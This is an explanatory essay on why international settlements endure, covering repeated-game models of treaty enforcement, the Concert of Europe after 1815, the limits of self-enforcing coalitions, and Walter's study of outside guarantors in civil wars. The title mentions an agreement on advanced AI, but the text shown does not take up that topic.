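# What makes international settlements last: self-enforcement, outside enforcement and internalized norms, and whether an agreement on advanced AI could have them

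## How agreements between states are kept when no court can compel them

An international settlement, such as a peace treaty, border agreement or arms limit, fixes who gets what, or who may do what, after a conflict between states or in place of one. Some settlements last a very long time. The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which limits warships on the Great Lakes of North America, is still in force. Others soon collapse, as when Britain and France made peace at Amiens in March 1802 and were at war again by May 1803. Political scientists explain the difference in four ways. A settlement may last because it suits its parties, because an outsider enforces it, because its terms change what the parties would gain by breaking it, or because its rules have become habits.

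All four explanations start from the fact that states, unlike private persons, have no court above them that can enforce their agreements. A buyer whose supplier takes the money and delivers nothing can sue, and a court can order the supplier to pay and send officers to seize his property. Firms often settle their disputes without lawyers, but they can go to court if that fails. International courts and arbitrators depend on the consent of the states that come before them and have no police of their own. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, a term that does not imply chaos. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) defines it as "the absence of an authority capable of policing agreements".

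States nonetheless make and keep many agreements. An international order is the set of settlements, rules and institutions that governs relations among the main powers in a period, such as the one that the victors over Napoleon built in 1815. A regime is narrower, covering the rules and bodies that govern one issue among states, such as nuclear non-proliferation. The standard academic definition, in *Structural causes and regime consequences*, also includes principles, norms and procedures around which governments' expectations converge. Scholars disagree about how much regimes matter. Some dismiss them as ineffectual, some think they matter only under limited conditions, and others regard them as an integral part of international relations. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes their existence as an apparent anomaly for Realism, the school that explains world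 politics by power and self-help.

The economist Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, described how a bargain can hold without a court. Each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. Telser had buyers and sellers in mind, but the idea also fits statecraft, and Telser opened a later chapter of the same title with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler need not keep faith against his own interest. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to keep at every stage, given what the others will do if it does not. In external enforcement, someone outside the bargain who can punish or protect the parties secures their compliance. A guarantor is a state or body that promises to enforce a settlement between others.

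### Lasting is not the same as achieving

A treaty that requires nothing of states can last indefinitely. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure what a treaty achieves by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The paper responds to a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even though nobody punishes violations. These scholars attributed breaches mainly to vague wording, weak administration and events outside governments' control, and so favoured help and consultation over penalties.

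Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties without enforcement, but they reject the inference that enforcement is unimportant. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras in two districts make equally few mistakes, although one has cut its rehearsals by 75 percent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may now be playing easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and if they mostly choose ones that require modest changes, high compliance without enforcement is unsurprising and gives little reason to expect similar compliance with steep arms cuts.

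Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at negotiation. He argues that governments have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable, so the treaties scholars can observe are mostly ones whose enforcement problems seemed solvable from the start. There is also some secondhand evidence from treaty outcomes. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites Hoffman and colleagues as finding that treaties outside trade and finance have often missed their aims, and that enforcement mechanisms are the main feature that could improve them.

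Depth is hard to measure because it requires estimating what governments would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues call their own measures crude and concede that a treaty can look shallow only because its subject offers little room for cooperation. Still, without such an estimate, a settlement's long life is weak evidence that it restrained anyone.

### The repeated game and slow detection

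The simplest model of a treaty that no court can enforce is a game in which two states choose in each period whether to comply or cheat. Suppose each state gets C = 3 per period if both comply and R = 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. If the states met only once, they would face a prisoners' dilemma. Each would cheat whatever the other did, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so both would get 1 when they could have had 3.

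Repetition changes the calculation, because a cheater now has something to lose. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government puts on the next period relative to the present one. It is low for a government that is desperate, or that doubts whether the agreement will still matter next year. Let k be the number of periods before the other side answers the cheating, and suppose that the answer is a permanent end to cooperation, a rule that game theorists call the grim trigger. Complying for ever is worth C/(1−δ). Cheating brings T for k periods and R from then on, which is worth [T(1−δ^k) + Rδ^k]/(1−δ). Compliance pays at least as well when

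δ^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or one half. The table gives the smallest δ that satisfies the condition, both for these payoffs and for a case where cheating is more tempting because it yields 9.

| Periods before cheating is answered | Smallest δ if cheating pays 5 | Smallest δ if cheating pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
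| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

A government with δ = 0.8 keeps the original bargain if the other side responds to cheating within three periods and breaks it if the response takes four, even though its character and interests are the same in both cases. The interval k is the time before the cheater is penalized, in which the other side must notice the cheating, become confident that it has happened, and act. Fearon's 1998 model has the same structure in continuous time, with a detection lag in place of k. He observes that if states could detect and respond to cheating instantly, there would be no enforcement problem.

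The model also implies that agreements are easier to sustain when breakdown is more painful. If R falls from 1 to 0, the one-period threshold drops from 0.50 to 0.40. Fearon finds that between equally powerful states, even-handed agreements are easier to enforce than lopsided ones, because the side with the worse deal has more reason to renege. A weak state will accept worse terms because breakdown would hurt it badly. The longer an agreement will bind, the more a state gains by holding out for better terms, so states that care more about the future may keep their treaties faithfully but take years to conclude them.

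Downs and colleagues use a related model to show why deep treaties are harder to sustain. They take two states that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty and set the discount factor δ at 0.95. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts deepen.

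All of this assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefer peace to a face-to-face fight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot, and repetition does not help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. In the terms used above, k is infinite, and no δ below 1 meets the condition.

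### The assurance game

Parties to an agreement are not always tempted to cheat. If the reward for cheating a complier falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, each state prefers to comply if the other complies (3 against 2) and to break the agreement if the other does not (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, and the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other side will do. Here a state should comply if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to comply. If being cheated is a disaster, with a payoff of, say, −4 instead of 0, it needs to be about 83 percent sure.

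Fearon thinks two governments in this position could simply talk, and finds it far-fetched that they would miss the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. That seems right if each knows the other's payoffs, but often they do not. A rival that would gain 5 by cheating will give the same assurances as one that would gain 2, so a government cannot use those assurances to tell which kind of rival it faces. Verification, or checking that other parties are complying, can help in such cases.

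Repetition can turn a prisoners' dilemma into an assurance game. With the original payoffs and δ = 0.9, each state chooses once between complying for as long as the other does and cheating from the outset. A complier responds to cheating after one period. If both comply, each gets 30 over the life of the agreement. A cheater facing a complier gets 14, the complier gets 9, and two cheaters get 10 each. Complying is now the better choice against a complier, though cheating is still better against a cheater. A state needs only a 6 percent chance that the other will comply for complying to be the better choice. Slower detection or a heavier loss for the victim raises that figure.

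### Two reasons why good bargains fail

In a 1995 article, Fearon asked why states ever fight. War is costly for both sides, so there should always be some peaceful division that both would prefer. In his example, two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

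He finds essentially two answers for rational governments. One is that they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. In 1903 Russia refused repeated Japanese offers of compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it believed Japan would not dare attack. Japan knew much more about the balance of forces but could not convince the Russians, who had no reason to believe boasts. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, winning would have been harder.

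The other answer is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would like now fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. This can happen even when both sides are fully informed. If whoever attacks first in the $100 example wins with probability 0.8, a surprise attack is worth $60 to either side. The $100 cannot be divided to give both states $60, so no division is safe, although both would rather split the money evenly than fight. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every peaceful bargain. He argues that even in July 1914 they mostly narrowed the room for compromise. He gives more weight to shifts in power, meaning changes in what each side could win by fighting, and to concessions that strengthen the side receiving them. Finland refused in 1939 to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union partly because it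 expected Stalin to use them to extract more. War followed, though Fearon judges that both sides had wished to avoid it.

Fearon also considered the possibility that some issues cannot be divided, but found it less convincing; Powell (2006) holds that such cases are really commitment problems. *War Is in the Error Term* objects more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a given dispute ends in fighting is something like a coin toss. Fearon concedes that anarchy and private information are always present and so cannot alone explain why one bargain fails and another holds. Distinguishing information problems from commitment problems is useful for settlements because the remedies differ. Disclosure can solve an information problem, but a commitment problem remains unless something also changes what the parties will later want to do or be able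 to do.

### Enforcement by degrees

The line between self-enforcement and external enforcement is hard to draw in actual agreements. Under Telser's definition of self-enforcement, no outsider finds violations, assesses the damage or imposes the penalty. But an agreement can give one of these jobs to an outsider and leave the rest to the parties.

*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, which compares how different regimes hold their members to account, describes independent inspection as characteristic of disarmament treaties. If the inspectors can only report violations, any penalty has to come from the other parties, so the treaty is still self-enforcing by the definitions above. The inspectors may nevertheless determine whether it survives. If they cut the delay before the other parties respond from four periods to one, the required δ falls from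 0.84 to 0.50. In a study of private judges at medieval trade fairs, the economists Paul Milgrom and Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast ask what formal institutions add if reputation already keeps merchants honest. For treaties, part of the answer is faster and more reliable information, though it has no value if the parties don't act on it.

Suppose that an outside guarantor would take 4 more points from any discovered cheater in every later period. Breakdown then yields −3 instead of 1, and the one-period threshold for δ falls from 0.50 to 0.25. But no court can compel even a neutral guarantor to keep its promise, and if there is only an even chance that it will act, the threshold is 0.33. The strength of outside enforcement therefore depends on how likely the guarantor is to act and how severely it would punish. Enforcement is harder when the guarantor is one of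 the two states in the bargain. It can hold the weaker side to the lower threshold, but it will not punish itself, so its own compliance still has to meet the ordinary threshold of 0.50.

Enemies can enforce an agreement without an outsider by holding hostages. Medieval rulers sometimes sealed a peace by exchanging sons. Fearon's modern counterpart is the superpowers' spy satellites, which each side left alone because it knew that if it attacked the other's, it would lose its own. Hostages are a poor substitute for quick detection, however. If a discovered cheater forfeits something worth 4 in addition to losing the agreement, the threshold discount factor for keeping the agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.29 if the other side responds after one period, but only from 0.84 to 0.80 if the response takes four. *Credible Commitments and International Cooperation* (Leeds 2000) argues more generally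 that parties can replace a guarantor with provisions that restrict their own future conduct or protect their partners. If a neutral keeper holds the hostages, the agreement again depends on an outsider.

A member of the World Trade Organization can bring a claim against another through a formal dispute system, but enforcement depends on the members' exchange of concessions. More outside coercion does not always make an agreement stronger. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Stephan cites evidence from private contracts that coercive sanctions can reduce the parties' own willingness to perform, and argues that the same can happen with treaties. By this argument, domestic courts, which have officers to carry out their orders, are right not to enforce an international agreement unless its framers have clearly asked them to.

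## The view that settlements last only while they suit their parties

Under Telser's condition, a party stops keeping an agreement when it gains more by stopping than by continuing. This suggests that a settlement lasts only while its terms match what each party wants and what each could take by force. Machiavelli, in the passage Telser quotes, also excused a ruler from keeping his word "when the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist". Realists conclude that a treaty mostly reflects the distribution of power when it was signed, and that it lasts about as long as that distribution does.

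The best evidence for this account is the Concert of Europe, the loose arrangement by which Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and France managed the continent after Napoleon's defeat. They fought no war among themselves for almost forty years, although no court or guarantor could enforce the peace. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, explains the peace as a self-enforcing equilibrium, meaning that no state could gain by breaking it alone.

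In his account, a state keeps to a settlement because it is satisfied or because it is deterred. Deterrence requires another state that has an interest in resisting a violation, because the violation would hurt it, and that is strong enough to inflict serious losses on the violator. Both satisfaction and deterrence depend on the settlement's terms, which determine who is satisfied and who would be hurt by a violation.

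### What each power had to defend

The victors redrew the map of Europe at the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15. Slantchev's account shows that each power's share matched its strength fairly closely.

| Power | Soldiers in 1816 | Main gains or position | Reason to uphold the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 800,000 | Most of the Duchy of Warsaw | It had what it wanted in the west |
| Britain | 255,000, plus the dominant navy | Overseas naval bases; friendly states in Holland and Hanover | It wanted no continental land, only that nobody dominate the continent |
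| Austria | 220,000 | Lombardy and Venetia; formal leadership in Germany | It needed the other powers' support to keep them |
| France | 132,000 | Roughly its 1790 borders; a seat among the great powers | It would face the other four if it attacked |
| Prussia | 130,000 | The Rhineland and part of Saxony | It lay between France and Russia |

Tsar Alexander I would not compromise over Poland. He told the French negotiator Talleyrand that he had 200,000 men in the duchy and said, "Let them drive me out if they can!" Austria and Britain gave way. With Poland secure, Alexander dropped his support for Prussia's claim to the whole of Saxony, and Prussia had to accept land on the Rhine instead. That put a Prussian army on the French frontier, as part of a line of middling states running from the Netherlands to Sardinia. The victors also kept only 38 of more than 350 German states. A French advance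 would now overrun a sizeable country, so that country's allies had more reason to fight for it.

The victors treated France leniently. The Duke of Wellington argued that if France lost too much territory, it would wait for a chance to take it back. France paid 700 million francs and hosted an occupying army, which left early. By 1818 France had joined the victors' alliance, but the other four members quietly renewed their own pact against it that year.

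Slantchev rejects the older explanation that a balance of power kept the peace, because power was not balanced. No group of central European states could have threatened Russia on land or Britain at sea. The arrangement worked because the two strongest states were content with it and had more to lose than to gain by upsetting it. So the realist claim holds up better if it refers to the distribution of power, however unequal, rather than to a balance among equals.

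The treaties also did not oblige anyone to defend the territorial settlement. A British memorandum of 1818 observed that any state might resent a breach, but that none had a duty to act. Slantchev regards this as a strength, because a system that requires everyone to respond to every violation tempts each member to leave the work to others. In the Concert, the states that a particular change would harm had their own reasons to resist it.

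The settlement of 1815 resembled the Treaty of Utrecht of 1713. In both cases a coalition beat France, readmitted it quickly, formed an alliance to enforce the terms and held conferences. Yet the great powers fought each other 20 times between 1715 and 1814, and only once, in Crimea, during a Concert era roughly half as long. Conferences and an alliance cannot explain the contrast, since both periods had them. Slantchev attributes much of it to how territory was divided. Under the Utrecht settlement, Austria and Prussia held scattered lands that were hard to defend, and hundreds of small states were available to seize or trade, so some new coalition could always profit from undoing the last bargain. But Europe after 1815 had also just come through two decades of war and revolution, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of territory from that of this experience.

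### How the powers tested the settlement

If fear of resistance restrains dissatisfied states, they should sometimes test for resistance and retreat when they meet it. Belgium's revolt against its Dutch king in 1830 gave France and Prussia an opportunity to do this. Russia mobilized to put the revolt down but could not reach Belgium without crossing Prussia. France warned Prussia that it would resist an intervention, and Prussia stayed out. The French government knew that annexing much of Belgium would mean war with the rest of Europe, and King Louis-Philippe declined a Belgian proposal to give his son the throne. When the Dutch attacked in 1831, French troops drove them out and went home. France asked for a small border change, dropped the request when Britain objected, and settled for the demolition of some forts. The powers made Belgium independent and neutral. Fear of France was not the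 only thing that kept the eastern powers out, because a rising in Warsaw distracted Russia in the winter of 1830–31.

The crisis of 1840 was a harder test. France backed Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, in his war with the Ottoman sultan, and its prime minister, Thiers, was willing to risk a wider war. The other four powers revived their old alliance and imposed terms on Egypt. France mobilized close to half a million men, but the king refused to fight and forced Thiers out in October. Twenty-five years after Waterloo, the four could still combine against France despite their quarrels on other matters.

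### Why the Concert weakened

The settlement depended on Russian support, but Russia had less need of the settlement. The settlement also left out the Ottoman Empire, where British and Russian interests collided. Slantchev argues that Napoleon III, who could not challenge the map of Europe directly, used this gap to turn Russia against the system. Russian troops entered Ottoman territory in 1853, Britain and France went to war with Russia, and the peace of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a fleet on the Black Sea. Russia, which had been the strongest supporter of the 1815 map, now wanted to overturn these terms and cooperated with France to do so.

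Two crises over Schleswig, a duchy that Denmark was trying to absorb, show what the loss of Russia meant. In 1848 Prussia helped the duchy's rebels, but Russia, backed by Britain and France, warned Prussia off, and the Prussian king sought an armistice. When Denmark tried again, no such warning came, and Prussia and Austria drove the Danes out in 1864. Prussia went on to defeat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, and Russia used the war with France to repudiate the Black Sea terms. Slantchev doubts that the Concert could have contained Prussia for much longer in any case, because the Rhineland, which Prussia had accepted reluctantly in 1815, later became a base for Prussian industry.

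He concludes, pessimistically, that such a settlement needs a great war that at least one major power loses and that leaves the victors free to redraw the map. The victors must then leave the loser both reasonably content and convinced that another war would not pay. He thinks the Versailles settlement of 1919 did neither with Germany.

### Why large coalitions unravel

Under the Concert of Europe, any important change to the map injured a particular state. Many agreements instead protect something that everyone shares, so a violation hurts each party only a little and may give nobody enough reason to respond. Governments can sometimes avoid this problem by dividing the shared resource. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) gives the example of Iceland, which extended its fishing limits in stages from three miles to two hundred between 1930 and 1975 and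 could then keep foreign boats out. But governments cannot divide the ozone layer, or a fish stock that moves freely between national waters.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much a treaty can achieve when no third party enforces it. He treated a coalition as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, apply this test to a case where each country either exercises restraint or doesn't. Suppose that restraint costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1.

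A country acting alone would lose 2.5 to gain 1, so none restrains itself. Members of a coalition, by assumption, do whatever is best for them jointly. In a coalition of two, each act of restraint gains the pair 2 but loses them 2.5, so neither restrains itself. In a coalition of three, each act gains the group 3, so all three restrain themselves and each ends up with 3 − 2.5 = 0.5.

If one of the three members leaves, the other two give up restraint and everyone gets nothing, so each member stays to keep its 0.5. In a coalition of four, each member gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. A member that left would get 3, because the other three would continue their restraint, so it leaves. A member of any larger coalition would do the same, because leaving saves 2.5 and loses only 1. An outsider gets 3 by staying out of the coalition of three and would get 1.5 by joining. A working coalition is therefore stable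 only at three members, whether the world contains five countries or a hundred. In general, the stable size is the smallest whole number at or above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit it gives each country.

| Countries in the world | Total gain if all restrain themselves | Total gain with a coalition of three | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 75 | 22.5 | 30% |
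| 100 | 9,750 | 292.5 | 3% |

Raising the cost of restraint enlarges the coalition but does not help much. In a world of ten countries, all will join if restraint costs 9.5, but each gains only 0.5. The more there is to gain from a self-enforcing coalition, the smaller it is. A single departure also ends the cooperation. If countries decide in turn, the early ones refuse and leave restraint to the last three.

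A treaty can attract more members by asking less of them. Suppose that a hundred countries agree to a tenth of the restraint, at a tenth of the cost and benefit. A country would then gain 0.15 by leaving, instead of 1.5. If breaking a promise damages its reputation by 0.2, it will stay in the shallow treaty but would leave the deep one. The shallow treaty produces a total gain of 975, which is more than the coalition of three achieves but only a tenth of what is possible. Compliance with the shallow treaty would be excellent, as Downs and colleagues warned. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judges the emission limits in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, too generous, and adds that tightening them would not help unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance.

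The result depends on the model's assumptions about repetition and costs. Each country in the model chooses only once, whereas in a repeated game the threat of permanent breakdown could hold many patient countries together. Barrett's 1994 article also examines repeated games, but it allows only punishments that the parties would not later agree to call off. Permanent breakdown usually fails that test because everyone would do better by cooperating again after a breach, and a country that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaching. Barrett again finds that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. Economists have also found that, for some plausible cost curves, the stable coalition can be of any size.

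Laboratory evidence is mixed. McEvoy and Stranlund found that people formed profitable coalitions less often as the gap between members' and free riders' earnings widened, which suggests that resentment may block even the small coalitions the theory allows. They also report that most groups in an earlier experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues formed a coalition that included everyone, but those members joined before voting on what to do, so they did not know what joining would bring them. Neither experiment is strong evidence about governments.

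### Whether the view can explain any outcome

A sceptic may object that this view is circular, because it can infer from a treaty's survival that the treaty suited its parties, and from its collapse that it no longer did. Slantchev makes a similar objection to the historian Paul Schroeder, who explained the Concert of Europe by a change in statesmen's norms. Slantchev argues that Schroeder inferred the new norms from the restraint they were supposed to explain.

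But Slantchev's own account has a weak point of the same kind. When the Greeks rebelled against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, no coalition could have stopped Russia from going to war on their side, yet Alexander held back. Deterrence cannot explain this, so Slantchev says that Alexander valued the European system too much to endanger it. Alexander's restraint also fits a different explanation, from Mitzen's *Power in Concert*, that meeting and committing themselves jointly made the powers feel less free to go their own way. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, likewise finds that the focus on incentives gives only a limited sense of why the Concert succeeded.

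The best reply is to establish the parties' interests before looking at the outcome. Slantchev infers from Russia's gains at Vienna that it was satisfied, and he lists what would count against his view, including a Russian or British attempt to revise the European map and a French or Prussian gain that nobody opposed. He can also point to predictions from the time. In 1818 Friedrich von Gentz, an Austrian adviser, wrote that a Russian war of aggression against the Ottomans would lead the European system to catastrophe. That fits the war that began in 1853, though Russia also fought the Ottomans in 1828–29, after the sultan had declared holy war, and the system survived.

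Theorists who build formal models have to be similarly specific. *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (2021) models two sides that dispute part of their combined output and can either live unarmed or fight. In the model, peace depends on how destructive war would be, how secure each side's output is and how evenly the two sides share resources at the start. An observer could at least try to estimate all three before knowing whether peace held. The objection therefore defeats the unqualified claim that settlements last while they suit their parties, but not versions that specify in advance who wants what and who would resist.

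### Governments that must enforce treaties at home

The discussion so far has treated each state as a single actor, but a government that intends to keep a treaty may have to impose it on soldiers, firms or militants who do not. Japan's army in Manchuria began a war of conquest in 1931 without its government's authorization. In the eleventh century, local officials of China's Song dynasty encouraged traders to smuggle goods across the border with the Liao empire to the north, and both courts lost tax revenue. In 2013 followers of a claimant to the Sultanate of Sulu invaded Malaysia from the Philippines, whose government was unwilling to risk war over the territory.

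A version of Fearon's $100 example shows how such groups affect a bargain. Suppose the stronger state would win a war with probability 0.6 and fighting costs each side $20. War is worth $40 to the stronger state and $20 to the weaker one. If the weaker government fully controls its people, it will concede up to $80. But suppose a faction within the weaker state gains 50 cents from violating the settlement for every dollar conceded, less a fixed cost of $10. The faction will accept concessions of up to $20 without being forced. Beyond that, the government must threaten it with a penalty. Violations that go unpunished cost each state $30.

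If each dollar of penalty costs the government a dollar to impose, it can concede at most $60. It keeps $40, spends $20 on controlling the faction and is left with $20, the same as it would get by fighting. The stronger state gets $60 instead of $80, so in effect it pays for the other side's policing. If each dollar of penalty costs the government $5, it will not enforce any concession above $32, because tolerating violations would be cheaper. Fighting is worth $40 to the stronger state, so war follows even though both governments know everything about each other and neither wants to cheat.

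A defender of the self-interest view can absorb much of this by counting enforcement at home as one of the burdens of a settlement. The terms then have to suit the government despite that burden, and a government that is weak at home may get better terms than its armies alone would earn it. But the revised view is harder to apply, because an observer who wants to predict how long a settlement will last must know how well each government controls its own people. A settlement can fail because a faction grows richer or a police force loses its budget, even if the balance between the states stays the same. Such knowledge matters more for a treaty on trade, fishing or pollution than it did for the Concert, whose members bargained mainly over land that their own armies held. The people who would have to change their conduct under such a treaty are mostly private, and each has a reason to want to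 escape inspection.

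## The view that settlements need an outside guarantor

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, attributes the difference to disarmament. States that make peace usually keep their armies, so each can resist or retaliate if the other breaks the terms. The two sides in a civil war usually have to disarm, which leaves them unable to punish betrayal, so in her view only an outsider can make the settlement safe.

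### Why fighters will not disarm on a promise

Walter starts from the fact that former enemies cannot keep separate armies in a reunited country. A compromise therefore requires them to disband or merge their forces and to give up the regions and industries they control. A state that mistrusts a peace treaty can fortify its border, find allies or insist on a buffer zone. If the other side attacks anyway, the state is not much worse off than before it signed. Rebels who have disbanded have no forces left to defend themselves if the government attacks.

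Each side can see that the other will have reason to strike at that moment, and knows that the other sees the opportunity too. So neither can rely on the other's promise of restraint, even a sincere one. This is a commitment problem in Fearon's sense, and it remains after the parties have agreed on everything else. The sides negotiated seriously in 17 of the 41 civil wars that Walter studied, and drafted at least a ceasefire in 16 of those. Nine of the 17 still ended in outright victory for one side.

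Walter does not think the fighters can design a safe transition by themselves. If they disarm in stages, each side will at some point be too weak to defend itself, and an opponent who means to cheat can wait until then. Any joint institutions they set up would be untested and staffed by former partisans.

Even a small risk of betrayal may be enough to make a side reject a settlement. In Fearon's $100 example, fighting on is worth $30 to each side and an even split is worth $50. If betrayal after disarmament would cost a side the equivalent of $400, because many of its members would die, that side would accept the split only if it put the chance of betrayal below 4.4 percent. Walter similarly argues that the groups involved may well refuse a disarmament plan that is 95 percent free of risk, even though it looks acceptable on paper.

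An outside power can change this calculation by protecting both sides until a new government and army exist. A side that cheats then loses more than it gains, so the parties can believe each other's promises.

### The record of 41 civil wars

Walter tested the argument on every civil war between 1940 and 1990 that caused at least a thousand battle deaths a year and in which both the government and the rebels resisted effectively. She counted a settlement as successful if the sides had negotiated it, the opposition survived as a bargaining party, and the war stopped for at least five years.

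| Outside guarantee | Walter's definition | Wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 35 | 2 |
| Weak | The guarantor's leader publicly promises to intervene | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | At least 500 soldiers arrive before the parties carry out the terms | 3 | 3 |
| Strong | At least 10,000 soldiers | 2 | 2 |

Most of the 35 wars without a guarantee never reached serious talks, so it is fairer to compare only the 17 wars that did, six with a guarantee and eleven without. Settlements held in all six wars with a guarantee and in two of the eleven without one. If guarantees made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 440 times. The two settlements that held without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Peasant bands had fought much of the Colombian war, and the Yemeni royalists had to recruit tribes for each operation, so the parties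 had no organized armies to disband and could skip the dangerous period of disarmament.

Walter found that ethnic division, the ease of partitioning the country and the presence of a mediator had little or no link to whether a war ended in a settlement. Long wars were more likely to end in one, apparently because they drove the sides to negotiate. Among the 17 wars with talks, success correlated strongly with outside guarantees (0.78) and hardly at all with the war's duration (0.02).

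Two of the failures fit her theory closely. In Uganda in December 1985, the government and the rebels agreed to share a new army and its ruling council. Britain and Canada then declined to join the peacekeeping force, and the sides never carried out the terms. In Chad in 1979, a government of national unity took office, but the African force meant to police the ceasefire did not arrive on schedule, and the government collapsed within months.

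One weakness of this record is that outsiders may offer guarantees mainly where peace is likely anyway. Walter replies that in many cases the parties settled their political differences and still would not go ahead without protection. But Dwyer's *Window for Peace* (2017), a study of guarantees given between 1989 and 2014, lends the suspicion some support. She argues that outsiders are more willing to give a guarantee when they believe the fighters prefer a settlement to more war.

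Walter's coding also favours her theory. She lists the war in Chad among those without a guarantee, although three African states had promised troops. She counted very large foreign forces as a guarantee "if they brought peace to an otherwise war-torn state", so the outcome helped to define the cause. One of her two strong cases is Lebanon in 1976, although historians usually date the end of that war to 1990. Later researchers have retested her claim on larger sets of wars, with less absolute results. Her figures support the claim that guarantees work when outsiders honour them, but they don't show how often outsiders honour the guarantees they promise.

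### What Walter requires of a guarantor

Walter sets three conditions for a believable guarantee. The guarantor must have an interest in the settlement, such as old colonial ties, investments or an alliance. It must be willing to use force and strong enough to punish whichever side cheats. It must also show its resolve by taking on some burden or risk, for instance by stationing troops where an attacker would run into them or by getting approval at home in advance.

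In Zimbabwe in 1979, Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers, some of whom stayed in the camps where the guerrillas assembled. Robert Mugabe, a guerrilla leader, later called this "the really vital element", because it kept the Rhodesian army from attacking the camps. The white Rhodesians thought that Britain favoured them, and Walter believes this reassured them too, so the guarantor did not have to be neutral.

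She also found that a settlement needs less outside force when its internal terms are good. When Sudan's rebels made peace in 1972, their only outside backing was the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise, but the treaty gave the south its own government and tax revenue, and half the posts in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 settlement offered little more than a four-member cabinet, and 14,000 American troops backed it.

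### A guarantor for a whole order

Some scholars make a similar argument, known as hegemonic stability theory, about the world economy and the international order. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s became so deep and long because no country stabilized the world economy. A stabilizer would have kept its market open to goods that others could not sell, continued to lend abroad in bad times, and supplied cash in a banking panic. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was able but unwilling.

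In Barrett's example, each country gave up 2.5 by restraining itself and gained only 1 from doing so. But if one country were so large that it gained 3 from its own restraint, it would restrain itself whatever the others did, and they would benefit without restraining themselves.

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) puts more weight on coercion. In his account, the winner of a great war sets the rules on territory and trade and enforces them because it profits from them. The cost of enforcing them tends to rise faster than the winner's income, while its rivals catch up. Eventually a challenger expects to profit from attacking the order, and another great war usually decides who sets the next rules.

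The theory is hard to test because it rests mainly on two cases, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. Germany returned to high tariffs in 1879 even though Britain was still the leading naval and trading power. The Concert of Europe kept the peace for decades without a single state that could impose it. A dominant state is also a party to the order it enforces, and nobody can make it obey its own rules.

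### Who enforces the guarantee

The same difficulty applies to every guarantor, because its guarantee is also a promise that no court can enforce. If the original parties cannot trust each other's promises, it is unclear why they should trust a guarantor's. Adding a second guarantor to police the first does not solve this, because no court can enforce the second one's promise either.

Suppose the guarantor would lose 50 by intervening and values the settlement at 30. It will stand aside, and a would-be violator can predict this. The guarantee becomes believable only if something makes the guarantor lose more than 50 by standing aside.

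The simplest answer is for the guarantor to have a larger interest in the settlement. If the settlement is worth 60 to the guarantor, its promise is believable. But the guarantor would then have reason to intervene even without a promise, as the United States did in South Korea in 1950. In such a case, a promise helps by letting a potential attacker know that the guarantor would intervene. North Korea might not have invaded if it had known that the Americans would fight. A guarantee that depends on interest also weakens if that interest declines. *Enforcing Peace Agreements through Commitment Technologies* models foreign sanctions against a party that returns to war, and finds that they can lose their force when the states paying for them gain little or pay a lot.

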